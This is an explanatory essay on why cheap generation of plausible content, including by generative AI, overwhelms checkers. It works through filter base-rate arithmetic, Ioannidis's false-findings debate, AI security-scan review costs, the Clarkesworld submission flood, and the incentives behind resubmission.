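# When producing plausible content is cheap and checking it is costly

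## What it means for checking to cost more than producing

Editors, judges, employers and software maintainers all have to decide whether to rely on material that other people send them. When checking this material takes much more effort than making it, people can send more than anyone can check, and recipients have to accept some of it on appearance. Writers have long described this problem under names such as information overload, the Gish gallop and Brandolini's law. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, has made it more pressing because people can now, with almost no effort, make things that look right.

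The producer is whoever makes and sends an item, such as an article, a job application or a software bug report. The checker is whoever must decide whether to accept it. A full check settles whether the item is what it appears to be. An item is sound if it would pass a full check, and otherwise unsound. A quick check takes little effort and judges the item from its surface features. An item that passes a quick check is plausible, whether or not it is sound.

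Suppose the editor of a local-history magazine receives two articles about floods in the town, each making twenty factual claims. One writer spent three working days, or 24 hours, in the archives. The other wrote from general knowledge in an hour and filled the gaps with plausible dates and names. Both articles read well and list sources. The editor can read either one in ten minutes, but that won't show which one was researched. Looking up every claim in one article, at fifteen minutes each, would take five hours.

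Checking therefore takes about a fifth as long as writing the careful article did, and five times as long as writing the careless one. If a text generator now produces the careless article in a minute, the ratio of checking time to production time rises from 5 to 300, although the editor's work has not changed.

The careless writer could work fast because the article only had to look sound. An invented date had to fall in a believable year, and an invented source needed a believable title. The editor had to look up each date in the archive, and a false date took about as long to check as a true one. The editor also didn't know which claims were guesses.

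### Why puzzles seem to point the other way

Whether checking takes more work than producing depends on the task. Readers who know some mathematics or computing may expect checking to be easier, as it is with a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives this example along with others where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

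John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, went further in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He traced the intuition that checking is easier than solving to what computer scientists call NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Because problems are included in NP only if they have easy checks, they are little evidence that checking is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. It is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop.

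Commenters on the post found the example strained, and one offered a better one. A producer can make a semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors, by multiplying two large primes. Someone who receives only the product has to factor it to be sure it is a semiprime, which is very hard for large numbers. Another commenter objected that the checker can demand a proof and send back any item whose proof is too hard to follow. This works well for the semiprime, because the check becomes easy if the producer sends the two primes along with the product. Demanding a proof is less useful for a history of floods or a claim about diet, where no short proof exists. Formal proof checking, which a later section covers, is an attempt to increase the number of cases where one does.

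The puzzles and the flood article do not contradict each other, because they compare checking with different tasks. With a puzzle, people compare the effort of checking an answer with the effort of finding a *correct* one. The trouble described here arises when checking an answer takes more effort than making a *plausible* one. Anyone can fill a sudoku grid with random digits in a minute, but it will deceive nobody, because a quick check settles whether it is correct. A plausible item that is easy to produce causes difficulty only where it can pass a quick check and still fail a full one.

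How much harder a piece of work is to check than to produce depends on what the checker wants to know. In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) classes whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and whether it does everything its specification requires as hard. A formalized proof is likewise easy to verify, but a proof in ordinary mathematical prose is not.

### Older statements of the problem

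Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it (*Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon*, 2015, reproduces long extracts). A world rich in information is therefore short of attention, much as a world overrun with rabbits is short of lettuce. In such a world, "most of the cost of information is the cost incurred by the recipient". Simon suggested to friends that they work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. His argument applies even when the newspaper is accurate, so a checker with too much to read is in difficulty even if every item is honest.

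In the panel discussion of the essay, Simon discussed people who talk faster than their listeners can think. The listener finds the flaw in the argument only the next day, which is why Simon's father advised never signing anything while the salesman was present.

Speakers in a formal debate can't take another day to check their opponent's claims before answering. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), by Eugenie Scott, uses the phrase "Gish Gallop" for a debate in which a creationist speaks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes far more erroneous claims than the other side has time to answer. Scott was then head of the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution. She later wrote that she coined the name after the tactic's "most avid practitioner", the creationist Duane Gish.

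In Scott's example, the creationist says in one sentence that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, denied that the fossil record supports gradual evolution. The opponent then has to explain that Gould was discussing the rate of evolutionary change, not whether evolution occurred, and that scientists don't settle questions by how famous the speaker is. Even if the opponent answers several such claims, the audience is left wondering about the rest. Scott's remedy was to debate one narrow topic at a time, with ten minutes to present it, five for the rebuttal and two for a final reply.

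The best-known version of the idea is a joke that Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted on Twitter in January 2013. He wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He later said the idea came from watching a television talk show featuring Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, and the journalist Marco Travaglio, soon after reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a book about quick versus careful judgment.

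An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but Brandolini had not measured anything. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda and generative AI, calls the tweet "facetious", and the Effectiviology newsletter's *Brandolini's Law* treats the adage as a generalization that is sometimes wrong. Actual ratios vary widely. A mathematician may need only minutes to dismiss a hopeless proof that took its author months. At the other extreme, Jeff Yates, a Radio-Canada journalist who covers disinformation, spent three days checking a COVID-19 video that Yates estimated had taken fifteen minutes to make. Assuming eight-hour workdays, the checking took nearly a hundred times as long as the production.

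*VEX-Bench* (2026) covers one narrow case. It recorded what it cost AI models to write misinformation articles and estimated what it cost an AI agent to fact-check them. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer, an average article cost 1.38 US cents and the fact-check 17.89 cents, or 13 times as much. With two cheap models, Qwen3.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, an article cost about a tenth of a cent and the fact-check over 20 cents, or more than 100 times as much. The cost of checking hardly differed, so nearly all of the increase in the ratio came from cheaper writing, as with the flood article. These figures exclude human time and include the cost of checks that reached the wrong verdict.

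### The objection that one error is enough

Elliot Temple, a philosopher in Karl Popper's tradition of critical rationalism, thinks Brandolini had the asymmetry backwards. In that tradition, knowledge grows through the discovery of errors, and an error outweighs any number of merits. Temple's example in *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* is an airplane, which can crash because of a single mistake in the engine however good the rest of it is. On this view, a critic doesn't need to answer a long argument point by point, because one decisive error refutes the whole argument. For unsupported claims, a glossary entry on Temple's views, *Brandolini's Law*, says the complete reply is "Source?", which takes less effort than the lie.

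If every claim in the careless flood article is false, the editor's first lookup exposes it after fifteen minutes. If only one of the twenty claims is false, the editor, who does not know which one, will need ten or eleven lookups on average, or a little over two and a half hours. If all twenty are true, the editor needs all twenty lookups, because nothing less shows that the article is sound. Temple is right about the effort needed to reject an item once the checker has found an error, but the checker still has to search for it, and the search takes longest for items that turn out to be good. One commenter on Wentworth's post made the same distinction about software, noting that confirming a specific problem someone has pointed out is usually easy, and much easier than confirming that no problems exist.

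Asking for a source is a good reply to people who have none, but it becomes ineffective once producers routinely attach sources, real or invented. The glossary entry concedes that checking fabricated sources can take real research. A checker who discards every item without a source will also discard some sound ones.

Checking also takes more work when other people have to agree that the error is an error. A reply to Temple in the LessWrong discussion of the same post pointed out that a criticism can meet a counter-criticism, so knowing that a criticism is decisive is much like knowing that a proof is complete. An editor deciding what to print can often rely on private judgment, but a scientist in a public debate has to convince the audience too. Brandolini's adage is about refuting, which includes persuading an audience, so it fits public argument better than a decision to accept or reject.

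### A cost ratio worked through

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes an AI software security scan that cost $315 and produced findings that would cost $128,000 to review. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data-transfer tool curl, presented these figures in October 2026 in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*.

The company's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 basic instructions to look for security flaws in a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan ran for seven hours, cost $315 in fees for the use of the model and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated as high severity. Each finding is a claim that a particular piece of code is unsafe. The company then assumed that a security engineer costs $72 an hour and needs 30 minutes to read a finding, trace the code and reach a judgment:

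3,560 findings × 0.5 hours × $72 per hour ≈ $128,000

Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to check. Checking them all would cost about 400 times as much as the scan and take one engineer nearly a year.

One of the findings shows how the engineer spends the half hour. The scan reported a critical SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The code did build its query by pasting a value into a string, which is how such flaws commonly arise. But the value was a constant written into the code, and no user could change it, so the finding was wrong. The engineer could learn this only by tracing where the value came from.

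The 400 to 1 ratio is an estimate by Contrast Security, which sells a competing approach, monitoring programs while they run, and recommends it at the end of the post. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the company admits that many findings do not merit a review. A team that reviewed only the 1,000 high-severity findings would spend $36,000, or about 114 times the price of the scan. Years of other security testing had also removed the application's easy flaws, which probably raised the scan's ratio of false alarms to real discoveries. Even with these corrections, checking costs far more than producing, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

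The company also tried a more elaborate scan, in which several specialized AI agents traced how data moved through the program. This scan produced better findings and fewer of them to review. From a partial run, the company estimated that a full scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 including review. The review would therefore cost roughly $22,000 to $43,000, less than the scan itself. So a producer can reduce the checker's work by spending more. A company that scans its own code has a reason to consider this, since it pays for both the scan and the review, but an outsider who scans someone else's code and reports the results has much less reason.

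### From a cost ratio to an argument

Sources disagree about whether checking will still take much more work than producing as AI improves. Cunningham suggests that language models may be better referees than authors, which would make checking less work too. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that the gap will persist in science, because a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while a better checker still has to examine them one at a time.

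A high ratio does no harm by itself. An editor who receives one article a week can spend five hours on it. The harm comes through a chain of effects, each of which needs its own evidence. When plausible items become easy to produce, more of them arrive, and the bad share (the fraction that is unsound) goes up. It follows arithmetically that a growing proportion of the items accepted by even an accurate screening procedure are unsound. Quick checks also become less reliable, because fluent prose and correct formatting now take little effort to produce. More items therefore need a full check, until they exhaust the checking capacity, which is the total time and expertise available for full checks. The software researcher Martin Monperrus expects reviewers at that point to burn out, cut corners and end up approving whatever arrives. Producers save effort, while checkers either work longer or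 accept more unsound items.

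## How an accurate filter passes a growing share of bad items

A filter is any procedure that accepts some items and rejects others, such as a referee's review or an email spam detector. Two numbers describe how well a filter works. The false-accept rate, *a*, is the fraction of unsound items it accepts, and the sound-pass rate, *s*, is the fraction of sound items it accepts. A perfect filter would have *a* = 0% and *s* = 100%.

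Even someone who knows both numbers can't tell how many of the accepted items are unsound, because that also depends on what arrived.

### The formula

Suppose that *N* items arrive and that a fraction *g* of them, the input bad share, is unsound. Then *gN* items are unsound and (1 − *g*)*N* are sound. The filter accepts *agN* of the unsound items and *s*(1 − *g*)*N* of the sound ones. The output bad share is the fraction of accepted items that are unsound, and *N* cancels out of it:

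output bad share = *ag* / (*ag* + *s*(1 − *g*))

Suppose a scientific publisher's filter accepts 99% of sound papers and 1% of unsound ones. The publisher receives 1,000 sound papers every year and a varying number of unsound ones.

| Input bad share | Unsound papers received | Unsound papers accepted | Sound papers accepted | Output bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 1 | 990 | 0.1% |
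| 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 99% | 99,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 999,000 | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |

In every row, the filter rejects 99 of every 100 unsound papers and accepts 990 of the 1,000 sound ones. When 1,000 unsound papers arrive, ten get through and make up 1% of the accepted papers. When 99,000 arrive, 990 get through and make up half.

The publisher could easily miss this, because testing the filter on papers already known to be sound or unsound would give the same two rates every year. To notice the change, someone would have to fully check a sample of the accepted papers.

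The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of unsound items for each sound one. Dividing the accepted unsound items by the accepted sound items gives:

output odds = input odds × *a*/*s*

For the publisher's filter, *a*/*s* is 1/99, so the filter divides the odds that a paper is unsound by 99. If 99 unsound papers arrive for each sound one, the filter accepts equal numbers of each.

The acceptance rates for genuine and bad items affect the output bad share only through their ratio. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) defines a journal's credibility as the share of its accepted papers that are genuine, which is one minus the output bad share. The acceptance rate for genuine papers cancels out of the formula. Halving the acceptance rate for every kind of paper therefore makes a journal more selective without changing its credibility.

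The inverse ratio, *s*/*a*, is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much an acceptance should change our opinion of an item. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) points out that this ratio depends almost entirely on how often bad work looks convincing, because good work already looks convincing nearly every time. With the publisher's figures and an input bad share of 99%, raising the sound-pass rate from 99% to 100% would barely move the output bad share from 50%, whereas halving the false-accept rate would lower it to 33%.

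Solving the formula for the false-accept rate gives the highest rate that a checker can tolerate. If the publisher wants no more than 1% of accepted papers to be unsound, a false-accept rate of 1% is low enough when half the submissions are unsound. When 90% of submissions are unsound, the rate has to be about 0.1%, and at 99% it has to be about 0.01%.

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) derives the same limit for AI systems that generate possible discoveries, keep those that pass an automatic check and train on them. The bad share can rise even if the number of bad candidates stays the same, because new valid results become rarer as the easy discoveries run out. With a fixed false-accept rate, the system can eventually add errors to its collection faster than it adds discoveries.

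### What "99% accurate" can mean

A company selling the publisher's filter could call it 99% accurate, but a buyer might understand that in several ways. It could mean that the filter accepts 99% of sound papers and rejects 99% of unsound ones, or that 99% of all its decisions are correct. The buyer might also take it to mean that 99% of accepted papers are sound. For a filter that meets the first definition, that figure is right when half the submissions are unsound, but much too high when 99% are.

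The share of correct decisions is an especially poor guide. Given 1,000 sound and 99,000 unsound papers, the filter wrongly accepts 990 and wrongly rejects ten. That is 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, so the filter is 99% accurate. A filter that rejected every paper would also be 99% accurate, because its only mistakes would be rejecting the 1,000 sound papers.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. A test gives the right answer for 99% of people who have a disease and for 99% of people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it also gives a positive result for 9,999 healthy people. A patient who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The share of people who have the disease is its base rate, and ignoring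 it is the base-rate fallacy.

Quoting only one of the two rates can make a useless filter look helpful. Bichler and Gopal describe a trial in which referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. If a flag means rejection, the false-accept rate was 31% and the sound-pass rate 38%. With equal numbers of flawed and corrected drafts, 45% of the accepted ones would be flawed. The sample is tiny, but the two rates were so close that acceptance carried almost no information. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) shows that, for statistical tests, a positive result leaves the odds unchanged when the two rates are equal.

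Rates of 1% and 99% are generous for scientific review. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, automated tools for finding significant errors in manuscripts still miss far too many to work as filters. *SE Journals in 2036* (2026), written by editors of software engineering journals, cites experiments at AI conferences in which independent review teams disagreed on half of the accepted papers. If each team had rates of 1% and 99% and accepted about a fifth of submissions, they would disagree on about 5% of accepted papers. Some of the real disagreement must be about how important a paper is, so the false-accept rate can't be calculated directly from it.

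### The price of a stricter threshold

Many filters score each item, explicitly or implicitly, and accept those above a threshold. Raising the threshold in response to a rising share of bad items keeps out more unsound items, but it also keeps out more sound ones. As the threshold rises, the filter loses more and more sound items for each additional unsound item it rejects.

Suppose that the scores of sound and unsound papers follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread. If the publisher's filter accepts 1% of unsound papers and 99% of sound ones, sound papers must score 4.65 standard deviations higher on average, with the threshold halfway between the two averages. When 99,000 unsound papers arrive, the publisher can bring the unsound share of accepted papers back to 1% by raising the threshold about 1.4 standard deviations. The false-accept rate falls from 1% to about 0.008%,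 and roughly eight unsound papers get through instead of 990. But the filter now rejects about 19% of the sound papers, or 188 instead of ten, even though their authors have done nothing differently.

If the number of unsound papers grows to 999,000, the filter must reject about 39% of the sound papers to keep the same 1% standard. A weaker filter, which initially passes 5% of unsound papers and 95% of sound ones, would have to reject about 79% of the sound papers to meet that standard even with only 99,000 unsound ones.

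These figures assume that scores follow normal curves, which may poorly describe the few unsound papers with very high scores. Suppose that one unsound paper in 1,000 is made so well that its score can't be told apart from a sound paper's. These papers pass as often as sound ones, however high the publisher sets the threshold. If 99 unsound papers arrive for each sound one, they alone keep the output bad share at 9% or more.

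### A second filter

The publisher could instead keep the same threshold and send every accepted paper through a second filter with the same error rates. If the two filters' errors are independent, an unsound paper that passed the first still has a 1% chance of passing the second. The second filter then accepts about ten of the 990 unsound papers that passed the first, along with 980 of the 990 sound ones. The bad share of the output returns to 1%, and the publisher loses about 2% of the sound papers instead of 19%.

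Each filter divides the odds of unsound to sound papers by 99, so they fall from 99:1 to 1:1 after the first filter and to 1:99 after the second. The second filter also takes less work to run, since only 1,980 of the 100,000 papers reach it.

A second, independent filter does so much better than a stricter threshold because it adds new information. A stricter threshold uses the same score, so a paper whose score is misleadingly high still has an advantage. An independent filter checks something else, such as the data behind the paper, so the misleading score doesn't help the paper pass it.

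If both filters make exactly the same mistakes, the second rejects none of the 990 unsound papers that passed the first, and about half of what the publisher accepts is still unsound. Most real pairs probably share only some of their mistakes. If half of those 990 papers also pass the second filter, 34% of accepted papers are unsound. If a tenth do, 9% are. To find out how much a second filter helps, the publisher has to test it on unsound papers that the first one accepted, because a test on ordinary submissions won't show how many errors the two share.

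Such information is often missing. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reorganizing peer review, uses a measured correlation of 0.55 to estimate how noisy reviews are, but acknowledges that this figure can't show whether the noise is specific to each reader or shared by everyone who reads a paper. Adding readers averages out individual noise but doesn't reduce shared noise. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly argue that AI-generated successes from the same model or the same shortcut are correlated, so collecting more of them soon stops adding evidence. AI reviewers may share errors for the same reason.

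### Alarms about computer intrusions

Axelsson's paper applied this reasoning to software that monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when someone seems to be breaking in. Because the software has to pick out real intrusions, an alarm corresponds to accepting an item, and a false alarm to accepting an unsound one.

Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users. Its computers log a million records a day, and intruders attempt two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the detection software catches both and raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 100,000, the staff see about three alarms a day, and 66% of alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms are real. If it instead raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 1,000,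 it is still right about 99.9% of harmless events. But the staff then get 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real, so the software is nearly useless to them.

In published tests, several detection systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than this installation could tolerate. A few came close to the required rate, though Axelsson doubted that the results would apply to other networks. The numbers of events and intrusions were Axelsson's own estimates, and no experiments had measured how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

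Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse. Faster computers would log more events, while the number of intrusions probably would not grow as fast. A rising share of alarms would then be false, even if the software's error rates stayed the same.

### Published research findings

The most famous use of the formula is in medicine. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, treated a statistical test as a filter for hypotheses. Researchers test a hypothesis, for example that a food causes cancer, and claim a finding if the result is statistically significant. By the usual convention, a test of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, so the false-accept rate, written α, is 5%. The sound-pass rate is the study's power, its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Ioannidis wrote power as 1 − β and the ratio of true to false hypotheses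 in a field as *R*. The share of findings that are true, which the paper calls the positive predictive value or PPV, is then:

PPV = (1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α)

This is one minus the output bad share in different notation. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) traces the idea to a 1987 paper by Browner and Newman, which compared significance tests with medical diagnosis.

One case in the 2005 paper is exploratory epidemiology, the search for links between diseases and possible causes, with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. If researchers test 100 true and 1,000 false hypotheses in studies with 80% power, they find 80 true effects and 50 false ones, so 62% of their findings are true.

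Ioannidis then added a term for bias, the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a finding but are reported as one because of poor design, selective reporting or manipulation. With 30% bias, 285 of the 950 correctly negative results on false hypotheses become findings, as do six of the 20 missed true effects. The totals are then 86 true findings and 335 false ones, so only 20% of the findings are true.

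Most findings can be false even without bias. If researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia and only ten of the links are real, then with 60% power they will find six of the ten, plus about 5,000 false links. Only about one finding in 1,000 is then true. From calculations like this, Ioannidis concluded that most findings are false for most research designs and most fields.

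In the main published criticism, *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature* (2007), Goodman and Greenland accepted Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability behind the formula, and disputed the inputs. They agreed that false findings are more common than many readers suspect, but considered the claim that most findings are false unproven. They noted that 30% bias raises the false-accept rate from 5% to 34%. Without bias, 62% of findings in the epidemiology case would be true instead of 20%. They argued that a number with such a large effect needed strong evidence, and that there was little evidence on how common the worst practices were.

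They also thought that the formula's bias term gave unequal faults the same penalty. Suppose a trial shows that a drug improves heart function but does not reduce deaths. A report that emphasizes heart function and plays down the lack of effect on deaths still gives readers the evidence, while one that manipulates the death figures deceives them.

Goodman and Greenland also objected that Ioannidis treated every significant result alike, however strong. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no effect, is 0.05 or less. They considered a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true, tested in a study with 80% power. If readers learn only that the p-value was 0.05 or less, the chance that the hypothesis is true rises to 14%. If they learn that it was exactly 0.001, the chance rises to 50%. Likewise, a paper that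 scores far above the threshold of the publisher's filter is more likely to be sound than one that just reaches it.

In the examples, the only types of study that ended up with at least a 50% chance of being right were those that Ioannidis had given at least that chance at the start. Goodman and Greenland took this to mean that the conclusion differed little from the assumptions.

Ioannidis (2007), in the *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, called the two sides' methods practically identical and defended the inputs. He argued that even without bias, most findings from research other than large trials and meta-analyses were probably false, and that the rates at which later studies refuted findings matched the estimates that included bias. He added that even if studies made no chance errors, a finding could be more likely true than false only if the bias was smaller than *R*, which means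 less than 10% in the epidemiology case.

Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, collected the p-values reported in the abstracts of 77,430 papers from five leading medical journals and estimated that 14% of the reported findings were false. However, researchers and journals favor significant results, and *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023) explains that this selection is the main difficulty for any such estimate. The formula is sound, but the share of false findings in medicine remains in dispute because nobody has measured the formula's inputs well.

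Replication can work as a second filter. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that it raises the share of true findings. In the epidemiology case without bias, independent repeats of the studies behind the 130 findings would confirm 64 true findings and two or three false ones, so about 96% of the confirmed findings would be true. If the original studies and the repeats both had 30% bias, the repeats would confirm 74 true findings and 112 false ones, so only 40% would be true. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) argues that sound exploratory research can produce a low share of true findings, and that validation studies are the way to correct this.

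### What the calculation assumes

The table for the publisher holds both error rates fixed while the number of unsound papers grows. In practice, the false-accept rate can change even if the checker works as before. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied what happens when a checker has time to verify only a few claims in each item. Suppose the magazine editor looks up five of the twenty claims in the flood article, chosen at random, and two of the twenty are false. The editor will miss both 55% of the time. If the writer adds sixty true claims and the editor still checks five, the editor will miss both 88% of the time. The longer article contains no more errors, but it is more likely to be accepted.

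To test this, Bańka and Chudziak assembled artificial documents from claims already labeled as supported or unsupported. Half the documents were reliable, meaning they contained only supported claims, and each of the others contained two unsupported claims. A simulated checker verified five claims per document and judged each one correctly. When documents had ten claims, 82% of those it accepted were reliable. When they had eighty, only 53% were, compared with 50% if it had accepted every document. To keep the share at 80% or more, the checker would have to verify five claims in a ten-claim document and forty in an eighty-claim document.

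A single false-accept rate also hides differences among unsound items. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed papers from papers that are technically valid but trivial. An automatic check for errors may stop most flawed papers, but it can't stop trivial ones. If trivial papers become more common, the overall false-accept rate rises even though the check hasn't changed. Sound-pass rates vary too. *Statistical Significance Revisited* objects to the assumption that power is the same for every true hypothesis in a field. Generative AI may also make unsound items harder to tell from sound ones, which would raise the false-accept rate directly.

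The table is also based on one attempt per paper. If authors resubmit rejected papers, and an unsound paper has a 1% chance of acceptance each time, more than 1% of unsound papers eventually get in.

Finally, the share of submissions that are unsound has to rise, which happens only if unsound papers multiply faster than sound ones. If both became ten times as common, the publisher would accept ten times as many unsound papers, but they would make up the same share of accepted papers as before.

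## Why the bad share rises when production gets cheap

Whether unsound items multiply faster than sound ones depends on who starts submitting when production gets easier, how often producers try again after a rejection, and how carefully they tailor their items to pass the filter.

### The decision to submit

Suppose a producer earns $1,000 if the checker accepts an item and nothing otherwise. A producer who cares only about money gains by submitting when

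chance of acceptance × reward > cost of making and sending the item

A submission with a 2% chance of earning $1,000 is worth $20 on average. If it takes $200 of labor to produce, the producer expects to lose $180 and has no reason to submit it. If a text generator can produce it for $1, the producer expects to gain $19. People who report software flaws in the hope of a cash reward face the same choice.

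Suppose an accepted item earns $1,000. If an item costs $200 to produce, submitting is profitable on average only when the chance of acceptance is above 20%. If it costs $1, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A producer with a 90% chance submits at either cost, so the lower cost adds only producers whose chances are between 0.1% and 20%.

The scientific publisher's filter accepts 99% of sound papers and 1% of unsound ones. A producer whose papers are sound about 1% of the time therefore has a 2% chance of acceptance. When a paper costs $200, submitting is profitable only for producers whose papers are sound at least 19% of the time. When it costs $1, submitting is profitable for everyone, because even a producer whose papers are never sound has a 1% chance of acceptance, which is worth $10.

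Now suppose there are 100 strong producers, whose papers are sound 90% of the time, and 1,000 weak producers, whose papers are sound 1% of the time. At $200, only the strong ones submit, and ten of their 100 papers are unsound. At $1, everyone submits, and 1,000 of the 1,100 papers are unsound. The input bad share rises from 10% to 91%, and the output bad share from 0.1% to 9%. The weak producers also contribute ten sound papers that the publisher would not otherwise have received.

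The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which pays authors by the word and charges nothing to submit, received a flood of machine-written stories in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Its editor, Neil Clarke, banned about 100 people in January for sending machine-written or plagiarized stories, and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February, when about 700 genuine stories arrived. Clarke said most of the newcomers came from outside the science fiction community, attracted by websites and videos that promised easy money. The magazine did not accept machine-written stories, however well they read. Most were easy to recognize, but staff still had to deal with each one, and on February 20 Clarke closed submissions to everybody. He reopened them in March after adding checks to the submission system.

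### When cheaper production does not raise the bad share

Strong producers can use the same tools to write more, which limits the rise in the bad share. In the example, if each strong producer sends eleven papers instead of one and each weak producer still sends one, 52% of the papers are unsound instead of 91%.

The savings may also be smaller for sound work. Bichler and Gopal divide the work behind a genuine paper into execution, such as coding and calculation, polishing the presentation, and finding and interpreting an original idea. In their model, AI reduces the work needed for the first two but not the third, while flawed and trivial papers are mass-produced with almost no substance. Similarly, a text generator saves the careful writer of the flood article some drafting time but not the three days in the archives. Bichler and Gopal assume for simplicity that AI doesn't make ideas easier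 to find and interpret, which becomes less realistic as AI does more of the research.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, found signs that more people are posting papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, and that people are posting more papers each. In the first eight months of 2026, arXiv received 230,322 papers, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. Among people who posted mathematics papers, the share with at least five rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and the share with at least ten rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. The number of people with at least five rose by 81.6%, which implies that the total number of mathematics authors grew by about 17%. These figures measure only volume, so the extra papers could be better or worse than the earlier ones, and the most productive authors are not necessarily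 the strongest.

AI can also turn weak work into sound work, so the number of AI-generated papers doesn't show how many are unsound. If AI raised the share of sound papers from the weak producers in the example from 1% to 90%, the input bad share would return to 10%, even with eleven times as many papers. Bichler and Gopal cite a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories run by people used 936 AI agents to complete 936 studies, with their code and data. Judges who did not know which papers came from AI rated these studies above recent human preprints for experimental rigor and for how well the measurements supported the claims, but rated the human papers higher on novelty and significance.

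A flood can also raise the bad share by driving strong producers away. Bichler and Gopal assume that a journal's endorsement is worth less to an author when fewer of the papers it endorses are genuine. If a strong producer's paper still costs $200, they will stop submitting when the reward falls below about $224, while a weak producer who spends $1 will continue until it falls to about $50. The strong producers therefore leave first, which lowers the value of acceptance further. In Bichler and Gopal's model, genuine authors can disappear abruptly once the amount of junk passes a threshold. This result is theoretical and depends on readers noticing the decline.

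### Trying again after a rejection

A rejected paper can go to another journal, or back to the same one under a new title. If the filter has a false-accept rate of *a* and each verdict is independent of the others, the chance that an unsound paper gets in at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

With a false-accept rate of 1%, a producer has about a 10% chance of getting a bad paper accepted in ten attempts, a 50% chance in 69, and a 90% chance in 230. If acceptance is worth $1,000, a producer who pays $1 an attempt spends at most $69 for a 50% chance of getting it, while one who pays $200 an attempt could spend $13,800. Since a rejection does not change the odds of the next attempt, a producer who had reason to try once has the same reason to continue until a paper is accepted.

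Suppose equal numbers of authors have written sound and unsound papers, and each author submits up to ten times, stopping once accepted. Sound papers need an average of 1.01 submissions and unsound ones 9.6, so about 90% of submissions are unsound even though only half of the papers are. Nearly 10% of unsound papers are eventually accepted, and they make up about 9% of accepted papers, compared with 1% if each author had submitted once. Resubmission alone causes this increase, since there are no new authors and the filter is as accurate as before.

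Resubmitting helps less if checkers tend to agree. In the extreme case, one unsound paper in 100 gets past every referee and the other 99 get past none. The false-accept rate is then still 1% on the first attempt, and resubmitting never raises it. If one unsound paper in ten has a 10% chance of being accepted at each attempt and the others have none, the rate starts at 1% and levels off at 10% with repeated attempts. Real verdicts probably fall between full agreement and independence. In the conference experiments mentioned earlier, separate review teams disagreed on half of the accepted papers, so a second attempt could easily have ended differently.

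Checkers can also remember what they have rejected. If a publisher recognizes a resubmitted paper and turns it away, the author has only one attempt. This fails when journals don't share their records, or when the author rewords the paper enough that nobody recognizes it.

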